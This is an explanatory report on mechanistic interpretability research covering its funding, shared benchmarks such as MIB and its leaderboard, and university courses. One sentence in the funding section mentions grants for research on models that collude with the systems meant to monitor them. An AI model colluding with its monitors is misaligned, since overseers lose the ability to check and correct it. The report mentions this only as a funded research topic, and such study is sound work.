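Applicants to Schmidt Sciences' interpretability programme were due to hear back in the summer of 2026. In June, the funder's *Awardees* list had nobody under that programme, and the news featured on its site up to 28 October included no awards from it. Schmidt Sciences does support people in the field through other programmes. For example, the June list includes Mor Geva and Tamar Rott Shaham under a postdoctoral award for Israeli women.

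### What a 10% cap costs a university

Indirect costs are research expenses that a university cannot easily charge to one project, such as buildings, electricity, libraries and accountants. US universities negotiate a rate with the federal government and add it to the direct costs of a public grant, which include salaries and travel. This rate is often between 50% and 65% at large research universities.

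Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs* set out a much stricter policy. A grant covers indirect costs only if the agreement expressly allows them, and then only up to 10% of the total award. The interpretability call allowed them up to that limit. Because the limit applies to the total award, it equals 11.1% of direct costs, a conversion that EPFL's *Schmidt Sciences* gives for another of the funder's calls.

Take a $1 million award and a university with a rate of 60%:

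| | Direct costs | Indirect costs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rate of 60% | $625,000 | $375,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences' cap | $900,000 | $100,000 |

The professor gets $275,000 more for research under the cap. But the university would usually charge $540,000 to support $900,000 of research, so it has to do without the $440,000 that the grant doesn't cover or find it elsewhere. The real gap is smaller, especially for a project that spends heavily on GPUs rather than salaries, because federal rules exclude large equipment and some other items from the calculation.

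A rich university can absorb the loss more easily than a poor one. Still, some public universities encouraged their staff to apply. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) advertised the programme to science faculty, mentioned its cap, and offered help with proposals.

### How a public agency chooses

NSF judges proposals on intellectual merit and wider benefit to society. Researchers usually propose their own topics, and outside experts review them. The funded projects can be only loosely related to mechanistic interpretability. NSF's *CAREER* grant to Zhengming Ding at Tulane University provides about $598,000 from July 2026 to June 2031 for models that reason with patterns people can recognise. Its grant to Chiara Sabatti at Stanford, *Explainability and reproducibility in AI-powered science*, provides $270,000 over three years, mainly for statistical methods in genomics, and will help train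 one graduate student.

These two awards are only examples, but the difference in size is large. Ding's comes to about $120,000 a year and Sabatti's to $90,000, while Bau's 2024 grant from Open Philanthropy came to almost $550,000. But Ding can plan for five years, and no foundation grant in the table above lasts more than two.

Foundations begin with a problem they want solved. Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for 300 words, promised to respond within two weeks, and aimed to decide on full proposals in about two months. Schmidt Sciences used both its own staff and outside reviewers. It listed fit with the research agenda first among its criteria, which also included scientific rigour. Its sister programme on trustworthy AI offers $5 million or more for the largest projects. There, it warned applicants against proposing a benchmark without a credible argument that it measures the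 right thing, and expected them to explain what everyone would learn if the project failed.

NSF's approach leaves more room for questions that no funder has thought of. The foundations can move faster and insist on comparisons that academic reviewers might not require. Their staff also know the field first-hand. Peter Hase, for example, works on Schmidt Sciences' interpretability programme while holding a visiting research post at Stanford (Schmidt Sciences, *Peter Hase*). This helps the funder recognise good work, but it also means that a fairly small circle of people both does the research and helps decide who gets funding for it.

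Governments have also begun to name interpretability as a goal. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an interpretability research programme led by the defence research agency DARPA with help from NSF, but set no budget. Britain has funded alignment research more broadly. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The project's funding has since reached £27 million, and its first 60 grantees come from across alignment research.

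### Money from companies

Public money makes up only part of that British fund. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also among the backers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a similar fund of more than $10 million, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies set up in late 2023. A pooled fund separates researchers somewhat from the companies whose models they study, though the companies still help determine the amount of money available.

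Smaller companies pay universities more directly. Mace AI is funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia who will work on interpretability and related subjects (UVA School of Data Science, *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*, 2026). The interpretability company Goodfire helped to pay for the New England workshop in August 2026. Boston University names one other sponsor, the Enigma Project, a Stanford initiative that combines neuroscience and AI. Such a workshop is also a good place for Goodfire to recruit researchers. There is no sign that either sponsor influenced the programme.

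### Did the money steer the research?

Funders' priorities and researchers' topics have changed together. In 2021 Open Philanthropy wanted detailed accounts of small parts of networks, and researchers produced some over the next two years. By 2025 it wanted methods that beat simple alternatives, and researchers were increasingly comparing their methods with simple ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe also thought that money had encouraged academics to adopt the word "mechanistic".

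The dates mostly support the view that funders followed researchers. In his call, Olah asked how language models store facts, and Bau's group posted the first version of the ROME paper, which addresses that question, in February 2022, two months before the awards. The Harvard lab had published its work on Othello more than a year before its grant. At Stanford, Potts and Geiger had been developing causal abstraction since 2020, five years before the gift. Their approach also fit the 2021 criteria poorly, because it starts from a proposed algorithm, whereas Olah had asked for methods that assume nothing in advance about what a network computes.

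Researchers also demanded stronger comparisons before funders did. In 2024, the organisers of the Vienna workshop asked for a "fair fight" with simpler methods. Sharkey and colleagues repeated the point in January 2025 in their open-problems paper for Schmidt Sciences. Open Philanthropy's condition followed within months, and Schmidt Sciences' own call came more than a year later.

The grants probably had more effect on who could do the research. Open Philanthropy funded Marks's postdoc position in Bau's lab and the start of Geiger's group. Seven of the 23 recipients on Open Philanthropy's revised list, including Ganguli and Grosse, are also Schmidt Sciences awardees.

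Funders are more likely to influence what academics study if those academics have not yet chosen a topic. In March 2026, Ohio State University held a seminar to tell its faculty what these two funders were looking for. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026) reports that Ohio State researchers had already won more than $800,000 from Coefficient Giving, for work on subjects such as models that collude with the systems meant to monitor them. These subjects are close to the ones in the 2025 call, but the researchers may have been interested in them already. A better test of the funders' influence would compare what successful applicants and those who narrowly missed out went on to study, but the funders would have to share their lists of rejected proposals.

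## Shared benchmarks and a public competition, 2024 to 2025

By 2025 funders wanted interpretability researchers to show that their methods beat the alternatives. This was hard because most papers on circuits tested a method on only one or two tasks in one or two models. From 2024 academics built common tests, and in 2025 they ran a public competition on one of them. The tests produced clear rankings, some unwelcome to people who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). By late 2026 researchers had also found that a circuit could rank first on the best-known metric without behaving much like the model it came from.

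### Three narrower tests

Each 2024 benchmark covered a small part of the field. RAVEL, by Jing Huang and colleagues, tests whether a method can separate one property of an entity from its others. For example, a good method should be able to change the continent a model gives for Paris without changing the language it gives. CausalGym, from Stanford, compares methods on linguistic tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

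InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, is a set of small transformers trained to implement hand-designed circuits. Researchers can therefore check a proposed circuit against the designed one, connection by connection, which nobody can do for GPT-2. However, hand-designed circuits only suit fairly simple tasks.

### How MIB works

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) appeared at ICML in 2025. Nineteen of its 23 authors worked at universities. Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and Sarah Wiegreffe led the project, and their co-authors included Bau and Belinkov. They wanted to compare different kinds of methods on the same tasks, and borrowed from RAVEL and InterpBench.

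MIB has two tracks. The circuit track compares methods for finding the components and connections that a model uses for a task. The causal variable track compares methods for finding where a model stores a particular quantity, such as whether to carry a one when adding.

Both tracks use four tasks:

- completing sentences like the one about Mary and John (40,000 examples)
- adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits (about 75,000)
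- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, where the prompt has already given the colour (260)
- answering grade-school science questions from an existing test, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge or ARC (about 7,500, in an easy and a hard set)

*MIB* includes the first two tasks because many researchers had studied them, and the other two because hardly anyone had. Methods that improve only on familiar tasks may not be better in general. The causal variable track also includes RAVEL's questions about cities.

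The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus a small model that the team trained in the style of InterpBench to have a known circuit. Some models cannot do some of the tasks. GPT-2 small, for instance, gets only 6% of the colour questions right, so there is little point in looking for the circuit behind its answers. The circuit track has 12 pairs of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately.

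Every example comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which are altered prompts that supply replacement activations. Two methods are comparable only if they use the same counterfactuals. In the circuit track, if John gives Mary something in the original sentence, the counterfactual makes a third person, such as Bob, the giver.

Anyone can download the training data and a public test set, but the organisers keep a second test set private. Participants upload their circuits, or the code for their features, and the organisers run the evaluation and post the scores on a leaderboard. For the Mary sentences, the private set uses names and objects that do not occur in the public data, so a method that has only adapted to particular names should do worse.

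### Scoring a circuit

To test a circuit $C$, *MIB* replaces everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual prompt. It then measures $m(C)$, the average score for the right answer minus the score for the alternative. Faithfulness compares this with the full model $N$ and with the empty circuit $\emptyset$, in which every component has its counterfactual activations:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

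A value of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's preference for the right answer, and 1 means it matches that preference exactly.

Researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted the components that help a model do a task. Others wanted every component that affects the task, including any that do harm, such as the two heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit that lower the right name's score. MIB therefore has two scores. Both consider circuits of many sizes, with $k$ as the share of the model's connections that the circuit $C_k$ contains:

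$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and 1, so a perfect score is 0. MIB estimates both areas by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% and joining the points with straight lines.

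In an invented example with three circuit sizes and the full model, the empty circuit scores 1 and the full model scores 5, so $f = (m(C) - 1)/4$.

| Share of connections | $m(C)$ | $f$ | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% (full model) | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |

From 10% to 20%, $f$ averages 0.75, which gives an area of 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The other two stretches add 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375 and 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625, so CPR is 1.075. The distance between $f$ and 1 averages 0.25 in all three stretches, so CMD is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.

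A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would have a perfect CMD of 0 but a CPR of only 0.9. The invented circuit gets a higher CPR because, at half the model's size, it favors the right answer more strongly than the model does. A real circuit can do this by leaving out components that shift the output away from the right answer.

### Estimating the effect of every connection

Most of the methods in the circuit track give each connection, or edge, a score and keep the edges with the highest scores. An edge carries the output of one component, $u$, into the input of a later one, $v$. Patching every edge exactly is slow, since even a small model has tens of thousands. Edge attribution patching (EAP) therefore applies the gradient shortcut of attribution patching to edges:

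$$\text{effect of the edge} \approx (a_u - a_u') \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are $u$'s outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts, and the last factor is the rate at which $m$ changes with $v$'s input, $a_v$.

The estimate can be badly wrong if that rate changes along the way. Suppose $m$ rises one-for-one with an edge's signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays flat. The signal is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, so replacing it lowers $m$ by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates that the edge has no effect.

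EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. At signals of 0.4 and 0.8 the slope is 1, and at 1.2, 1.6 and 2 it is 0. Multiplying the average slope of 0.4 by the change of 2 gives 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes that this method requires additional backward passes. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, blends the two prompts at the model's input, and the network computes the rest. Another, EAP-IG-activations, takes longer because it blends activations separately in each layer.

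EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both scores in *MIB*. For GPT-2 small and the Mary sentences, its CPR was 1.85, compared with 1.20 for plain EAP and 0.25 for randomly chosen edges. Exact patching scored 2.30 on the same test, but only 1.21 on Qwen, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 1.63. The team had run exact patching on fewer examples because it was slow. It also tests one edge at a time, like the approximations, so it can miss what happens when many edges change together.

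The small model with a known circuit produced a different ranking. AUROC, the score used for this model, is the chance that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it. EAP-IG-activations came first with 0.81. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71. A version of EAP that uses average activations as replacements scored 0.78, although it had done far worse than EAP-IG-inputs on CMD in GPT-2 small. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than random scores. The overall winner did not come first on the only model in the circuit track whose true circuit is known, though one six-layer model cannot settle which method is best.

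### Autoencoder features against raw neurons

In the causal variable track, participants submit a function that converts activations into features, and they specify which features hold a given variable. The evaluation swaps those features between two prompts and checks whether the model's answer changes as a simple algorithm predicts. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 does not. If the carry value from the second sum replaces the carry value in the first, the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42, and the model should too.

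These are some of the results in *MIB*, as the percentage of swaps that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers:

| Features | Position of the right choice (colour questions, Gemma 2) | City's continent (RAVEL, Gemma 2) | Carrying a one (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 52 | 63 | 37 |
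| Selected SAE features | 51 | 64 | 38 |
| The whole activation | 44 | 48 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the Stanford group's method for learning a rotation of the activations, did best overall. This is unsurprising, since only DAS learned its features from the algorithm's predictions. The SAE features, which came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, were no better than raw neurons. That comparison is fairer, because the same procedure selected both.

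This is a problem for SAEs, which are meant to provide better units than neurons. However, the track tests only variables that researchers had already thought of, while many people use SAEs to look for ones they had not. The algorithm that researchers assume the model uses may also be wrong. No method did better than chance at finding the carried one in Gemma 2, and the model may not add by carrying.

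Two other benchmarks from 2025 tested SAEs. AxBench compares ways of steering a model and of detecting concepts in its activations, using Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion weights. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and the best way to steer a model was to put the instruction in the prompt. SAEBench compares SAEs only with each other, using eight measures and more than 200 SAEs. In these tests, gains on the usual technical scores did not reliably lead to better results in practical uses, which weakens the case for judging an SAE mainly by how accurately it reconstructs activations.

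### Four teams and ten methods

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a shared task in 2025. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the call went out on 14 May and results were due on 1 August. Participants could submit to the leaderboard twice a week and write a report of up to four pages. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods, eight of them in the circuit track.

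In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods because they thought each was biased towards different components. Their parallel ensemble averaged each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble refined the EAP-IG-inputs scores with edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. A hybrid averaged all four sets of scores. Across three model-task pairs, the hybrid had an average CPR of 1.83 on the private test, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs, and about the same CMD. The parallel ensemble alone gave no average gain because it did badly on the colour questions.

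In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) at the Technion in Israel kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they chose edges. They had noticed that some edges seemed to help on one sample of the data and hurt on another, so they drew ten random samples from the training examples, scored the edges on each, and kept only those whose effect was consistently positive or consistently negative. For CMD, they instead reserved a share of the circuit for edges that help and filled the rest with the strongest remaining edges, whether they helped or hurt.

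Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the usual step-by-step selection with integer programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The sets it found had much higher totals but were hardly more faithful, which led them to conclude that the edge scores themselves were probably inaccurate. Their best combinations beat the standard selection in four of six cases on each of MIB's scores, mostly by small margins. For GPT-2 small, CPR rose from 2.49 to 2.51. Their baseline of 2.49 was already far above the 1.85 that the MIB paper gives for EAP-IG-inputs, perhaps because they built circuits from the scores differently, so a gain of 0.02 means little.

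Another team scored whole paths from input to output. On the Mary sentences, its method had a CPR of 2.24 on GPT-2 small but only 0.35 on Qwen, which was not much better than chance.

The only team in the causal variable track added nonlinear steps to DAS. On Llama 3.1, this raised the score for the variable representing a city's country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warned that such flexible methods may find features that the model does not have, and asked for more controls. Sutter and colleagues had already raised the same concern with their proof about unrestricted mappings.

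The turnout was smaller than the count of four teams suggests. Two of the teams came from LMU Munich and shared eight members. The Technion team included Arad and Belinkov, who had helped organise the competition. In total, 21 people wrote the four reports, fewer than had built the benchmark, and four of the 21 had also helped build it.

Turnout may have been low for reasons other than dislike of MIB. Researchers had only 11 weeks, and none of the circuit entries covered every model and task, which Arad and colleagues thought might reflect a shortage of memory or GPUs. Academic credit may also have mattered. A researcher with a better method can publish it as a full conference paper and choose the comparisons, whereas the competition offered a short report and a leaderboard entry. Later use of MIB fits this explanation, because papers continued to introduce new methods and used MIB as one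 test among several.

### The leaderboard in 2026

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) improved EAP by correcting a flaw in its gradients. Attention weights add up to 1, so reducing the weight on one position increases the weight on others. If two positions carry the same information, changing only one doesn't change the output, and the gradient makes both look unimportant. Their method adjusts the gradients to estimate the effect of changing such positions together. Its average CPR on the public test was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, while CMD stayed about the same.

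A Stanford group then took first place on the leaderboard. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of edges directly. At each step, the program picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that number of top-ranked edges, and adjusts the ranking so that the circuit favors the right answer more strongly. In September 2026, the method averaged 5.6 on the private test, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

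A circuit that copied the model perfectly would have a CPR of about 1, so an average of 5.6 means these circuits' outputs favor the right answers far more strongly than the models' outputs do. The definitions of the two scores imply that the same circuits would have an average CMD of at least 4.6, much worse than the roughly 0.7 that random circuits get. The mismatch is partly by design, since MIB lets a method build separate circuits for each score, but it makes the first place hard to interpret.

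Arora and colleagues themselves pointed out two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one size can make up for low values at others. Large circuits also count for too much. Seven of MIB's ten sizes are 10% or less, but that range supplies only about a tenth of the area. Random circuits get almost all of their 0.25 from large circuits, as faithfulness climbs from 0 at half the model to 1 at the full model (0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25). Arora and colleagues added a measure that gives small circuits more weight and counts how often the right answer beats the wrong one, which removes the reward for very high faithfulness. Their method still did well on this measure, though it came slightly behind integrated gradients on some kinds of component.

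A month later, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) reported in *Slaying the Hydra* that their method beat the leader's published circuits on CMD. They also proposed two further measures. "Kill" is the performance lost when researchers replace the circuit's activations, which tests whether the model needs the circuit. "Net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks, because replacing a circuit made of general-purpose parts would damage those tasks too.

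Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried to design a method that accounts for the backup heads that had surprised Wang and colleagues in 2022. When they patched the main name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the backups took over and so appeared more important, with an effect of 0.74 compared with 0.14 for the main heads. When they also held some later components at their original values to prevent them from compensating, the main heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

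### What a better score means

MIB lets researchers build on each other's results. Edin and colleagues could compare their method with seven others without rerunning them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes adding a new way of calculating gradients directly to MIB's code, which kept the rest of the comparison the same. Researchers also found the problem with the leading circuits quickly because their makers had published them and other groups used the same scores.

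The most serious objection is that nobody knows the correct circuit in a real model. *MIB* acknowledges that, without that knowledge, there is no practical way to check whether a circuit is complete. Faithfulness is therefore only a proxy for correctness, and researchers have now found cases where it selects the wrong circuit.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size from four common discovery methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave the model's own answers less often on new prompts. They suggest that replacing everything outside a circuit gives its components inputs they would not normally receive, so a circuit can score well by handling those inputs. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent cases, the ranking reversed in 96.

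MIB's rankings may be more reliable than these results suggest. MIB averages over many circuits and sizes, which should cancel some of the errors. It also replaces activations with ones from other prompts, which in most of Geng and colleagues' tests caused fewer errors than setting them to zero. On a task about comparing years, the error rate was 4.4% with activations from other prompts and 53.4% with zeros. Geng and colleagues' test for the better circuit also replaces everything outside the circuit, so it cannot reveal the true mechanism either. Still, if a score ranks the worse of two circuits higher this often, a small lead on the leaderboard is weak evidence of a better method.

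Another objection is that researchers may concentrate on a few old tasks. The MIB team tried to prevent this by including two new ones. But according to Mondorf and colleagues, the shared task required three pairs of model and task, and two of them used the Mary sentences. Those sentences also leave little room for improvement. When MIB came out, EAP-IG-inputs already had a CMD of 0.04 or less on them in all four models, compared with 0.22 on the harder science questions in Llama 3.1. Progress on the science questions would therefore be better evidence of a new method's value, but those questions need a larger model and more computation.

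Both of MIB's tracks also test only how well a method locates where a model does something. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small and described what each kind does, but MIB can score only the choice of heads. Barez and colleagues include a more basic question among the field's open problems, whether an objectively correct mechanistic explanation exists at all.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents a benchmark for circuit explanations. It tests whether AI agents can work out what a circuit's components do and how they fit together. The benchmark uses InterpBench's small models so that there are correct answers to grade against.

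## University courses and tutorials, 2022 to 2026

The first teaching materials in mechanistic interpretability were for people learning on their own, usually outside a university. By 2026, universities in at least four countries taught the subject, often using the same examples. By the end of the course, Stanford expects students to reproduce one figure from an existing paper, while Northeastern expects them to write a new paper.

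### Learning by rebuilding

Alongside its 2021 framework paper, Anthropic published exercises on its Transformer Circuits site in which readers write an attention head's weights by hand so that it carries out a given algorithm. Nanda and Smith later wrote a guide to the skills beginners need, because they thought most people greatly overestimated what was required. Nanda has since advised beginners to spend no more than a month on the basics and then try several throwaway projects lasting a few days each. He warns academics in particular against reading papers for months before writing any code.

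The largest set of exercises is ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a free programming curriculum that grew partly out of a bootcamp at Redwood Research. According to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), it had five chapters by August 2026, and the interpretability chapter was the longest, with twelve sets of exercises. The outline in *Unit 2*, by the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, shows the usual order. Learners first build a transformer, train it and generate text with it, then use Nanda's TransformerLens library to find induction heads. They can then choose from optional topics, including modular addition and the circuit for the Mary sentence.

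Most of these exercises are based on research papers. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes how one developer reproduced a paper's main results, typically over one intense weekend, and then split the work into small tasks. For the Mary sentence, the developer started from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook in which Nanda had retraced Wang and colleagues' analysis. Path patching has many variants, so learners begin with the simplest, which patches only a component's direct contribution to the final residual stream. They get hints where the developer got stuck, and each section ends with a satisfying plot or model output where possible.

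The developer left out causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues used to locate facts, partly because few people were still working on it. It also seemed unsatisfying to teach, since it mostly involves following an exact procedure carefully and contains few new ideas. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to keep unpaid learners interested, and they still learn other kinds of patching, but they get less practice at following exact procedures carefully, which is a large part of research.

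Universities have borrowed the format of ARENA's monthly challenges, as in Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*. Each puzzle provides a small trained network, and the solver has to work out the algorithm it uses for a task such as finding the largest number in a list. ARENA also drew its exercises on function vectors from a paper by Bau's group, and researchers from the group answered the exercise developer's questions. A function vector is a pattern of activations that stands for a task. Researchers can extract the vector for opposites from a model that has just seen "small:big" and "hot:cold". If they then add it while the model processes "The word 'fast' means", the model outputs "slow".

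### A semester at Northeastern

Bau's course "Neural Mechanics" ran from January to April 2026. Each team of about three had a doctoral student from outside computer science, a computing student, and a mentor from Bau's lab. The teams had to study how language models represent a concept from the doctoral student's field, and write a paper good enough to submit to NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. Bau Lab's *Week 0* explains that the teams were mixed because people already use language models in fields like medicine and law, but interpretability researchers have weak intuitions about which questions matter there.

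Students needed linear algebra, probability, deep learning and experience with PyTorch. On Tuesdays they learned a method, and on Thursdays the teams showed what they had done with the previous ones. Northeastern University (2026) lists eight weeks of methods, each of which helps with a different question:

| Week | Method | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logit lens | What would the model predict if it stopped at this layer? |
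| 2 | Steering | Does adding a direction to the activations change the output? |
| 3 | Evaluation | Does the model know the concept, judging by its answers? |
| 4 | Geometry | How do the activations for related concepts lie relative to each other? |
| 5 | Causal localisation | Which activations change the answer when patched? |
| 6 | Probes | Can a classifier read the concept from the activations? |
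| 7 | Attribution | Which words of the input mattered? |
| 8 | Circuits | How do the components work together? |

The first lesson of Northeastern University's course teaches experimental design as well as technique. In *Week 1*, students use NDIF's Workbench to repeat a published experiment in which a model translates from French to Chinese. The logit lens shows English words in the middle layers. This may be because the model translates through English, because the matrix that turns activations into words favours English after training on mostly English text, or because of how the model splits text into tokens. Students have to design an experiment to tell these explanations apart.

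After a week on training dynamics, the teams used the rest of the course to finish their papers. They repeated experiments, exchanged drafts for peer review, and gave five-minute talks on their best evidence. Final papers were due on 22 April.

### What the six teams found

Bau Lab (2026) recorded the final presentations, held the day before the deadline. The six topics were economic uncertainty, the emotional effect of images, geography, the identity of speakers in a conversation, political flattery, and power between people.

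The economics team used most of the methods in the table. It collected pairs of statements that differed only in how uncertain they sounded. Claude wrote many of them from real company earnings calls. Patching activations from the uncertain statement into its counterpart had the strongest effect at the full stop, where the model seemed to summarise the sentence. The team used the average difference in activations at that point as a direction for uncertainty. This direction sorted new pairs from the same dataset perfectly, but a direction derived from simple template sentences did badly on more natural sentences until the team corrected for how much the activations varied.

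The team then gave the model a real statement by a company executive and asked it to divide $1,000 between the company's shares and US Treasury bonds. The model put less into the shares when steered towards uncertainty and more when steered away from it. Because the effects were opposite, the steering was probably not just damaging the model's judgement. The team tried this on only 40 statements, and the experiment was less than two days old.

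The speaker team made good use of the older literature. It trained a probe to tell which of two people was talking and compared it with probes trained on shuffled labels, a check similar to one in the week's reading on probes. It also trained a probe only on turns without quotations and tested it on turns in which one person quoted the other. That probe was right 38% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It had apparently learned whose ideas the words expressed, which usually identifies the speaker, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

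Other results rested on less evidence. The geography team reported that a model planned a trip from Mumbai to London through Dubai and Frankfurt. When the team removed a direction associated with Protestant Europe, the model routed the trip through Delhi and Bangkok, but the team gave only this one example. The politics team suggested that models treat users invented by an AI as versions of themselves, which could undermine the many studies that rely on invented users. The team warned that its dataset was very small, and Bau told the team it had "fairly thin evidence right now".

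### Courses in other places

Stanford's first course on the subject, also in spring 2026, received more than 200 applications, far more than the instructors expected. Stanford (2026) lists staff from the university and Goodfire, including Atticus Geiger, who now works at the company. After five weeks of lectures, mostly on causal methods, students heard guests such as Nanda, Bau and Saphra. For the final project, described in Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, groups reproduced a key figure from a published paper with a mentor's help. Instructors graded groups on whether they had reproduced the figure and whether another student could follow their code and explanation.

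In Tel Aviv University's *Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Geva and Gottesman, 2025), students take roles in discussing two main papers a week and work through programming exercises. Michael Hahn's group at Saarland University runs a more traditional seminar, *Interpreting and Analyzing Neural Language Models* (lacoco-lab, 2026). Its page still carries the 2025 syllabus, in which students present papers in pairs and submit a question every week. Insightful questions earn two points and superficial ones earn one.

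The course at Amsterdam has the lowest entry requirements. *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (Carcassi, 2025) describes a planned four-week course. After a week of lectures and paper presentations, groups spend three weeks separately applying existing software to the same small model, trained on something simple such as mazes. They then compare their findings.

| University | What students need first | Main work |
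|---|---|---|
| Northeastern (US) | Mathematics, deep learning, PyTorch | A new research paper |
| Stanford (US) | A successful application | One reproduced figure (75% of the grade) |
| Tel Aviv (Israel) | Language processing and machine learning | Discussion, exercises and a project |
| Saarland (Germany) | Language processing or machine learning | A talk and weekly questions; for more credits, also an eight-page paper |
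| Amsterdam (Netherlands) | Some Python | Two presentations and about three pages of writing |

There were other courses in the United States. Columbia filled 29 of its 30 places in spring 2026, according to Columbia University's *LLM Interp and Alignment* (2026). At Utah anyone could sit in on a weekly seminar, and University of Utah's *CS 7930* bases enrolled students' grades on participation alone. The subject has also spread beyond groups that specialise in it. For the winter of 2026–27, software engineers at Saarland offered a seminar on models that write code, which Apel, Abdelsalam and colleagues (2026) called *Does Copilot Really Understand my Code?*

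Some conference tutorials introduced mechanistic interpretability to researchers in other fields. In August 2024, Lindsey, Alleman and colleagues (2024) taught neuroscientists to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Recent advances in interpretability of deep neural network models*. Participants first trained an SAE on a toy model whose true features they knew, so they could check whether the SAE had found them, and then looked at language models. *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) was a half-day session at ECIR, a European conference on information retrieval (the study of search engines). Its presenters, from Brown, Amsterdam and Tübingen, described the methods as largely unexplored in their field and went through the few existing studies in detail before a programming session.

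### What students read

University reading lists go back further than the popular guides that start in 2021 or 2022, especially on probes. Northeastern's week on probes includes a 2018 method for testing whether an image classifier relies on a concept a person has chosen, and a 2019 paper on checking probes against arbitrary labels. Its week on attribution includes integrated gradients, from 2017. Tel Aviv assigns a 2019 study that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from a model's activations.

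Courses still cover the history of activation patching unevenly. Reading lists at Tel Aviv, Saarland and Northeastern all include the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues, but none includes the 2020 study by Vig and colleagues on which ROME's analysis was based. Saarland pairs ROME with a reading on interchange interventions, the Stanford group's version of activation patching, and Stanford devotes a lecture to causal mediation analysis.

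"Interpretability in the Wild", which describes how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", is the closest thing the field has to a set text. Courses at Northeastern, Tel Aviv and Saarland cover the circuit it identified, as does ARENA. The three university courses also cover the logit lens, for which the source is still nostalgebraist's 2020 forum post.

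Instructors differ more in how much time they spend on sparse autoencoders. The Tel Aviv and Saarland courses cover them in at least part of a session, and Sarah Wiegreffe's 2025 course at the University of Maryland, *CMSC848R*, covers them in two. Bau's "Neural Mechanics" has no weekly lecture about them. Wiegreffe also spends two sessions on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, which doesn't have its own week in Bau's course either.

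Byron Wallace's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), taught at Northeastern University in the same term but at different hours, covered much of the missing criticism. Its readings include a paper reporting that SAEs can seem to interpret networks with random weights, and two on "interpretability illusions", in which a convincing explanation turns out to be wrong. Wallace also assigned experiments on whether explanations help people make decisions. In many sessions, one student summarised the reading, another argued for its strengths, and a third criticised it.

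### A paper as the goal

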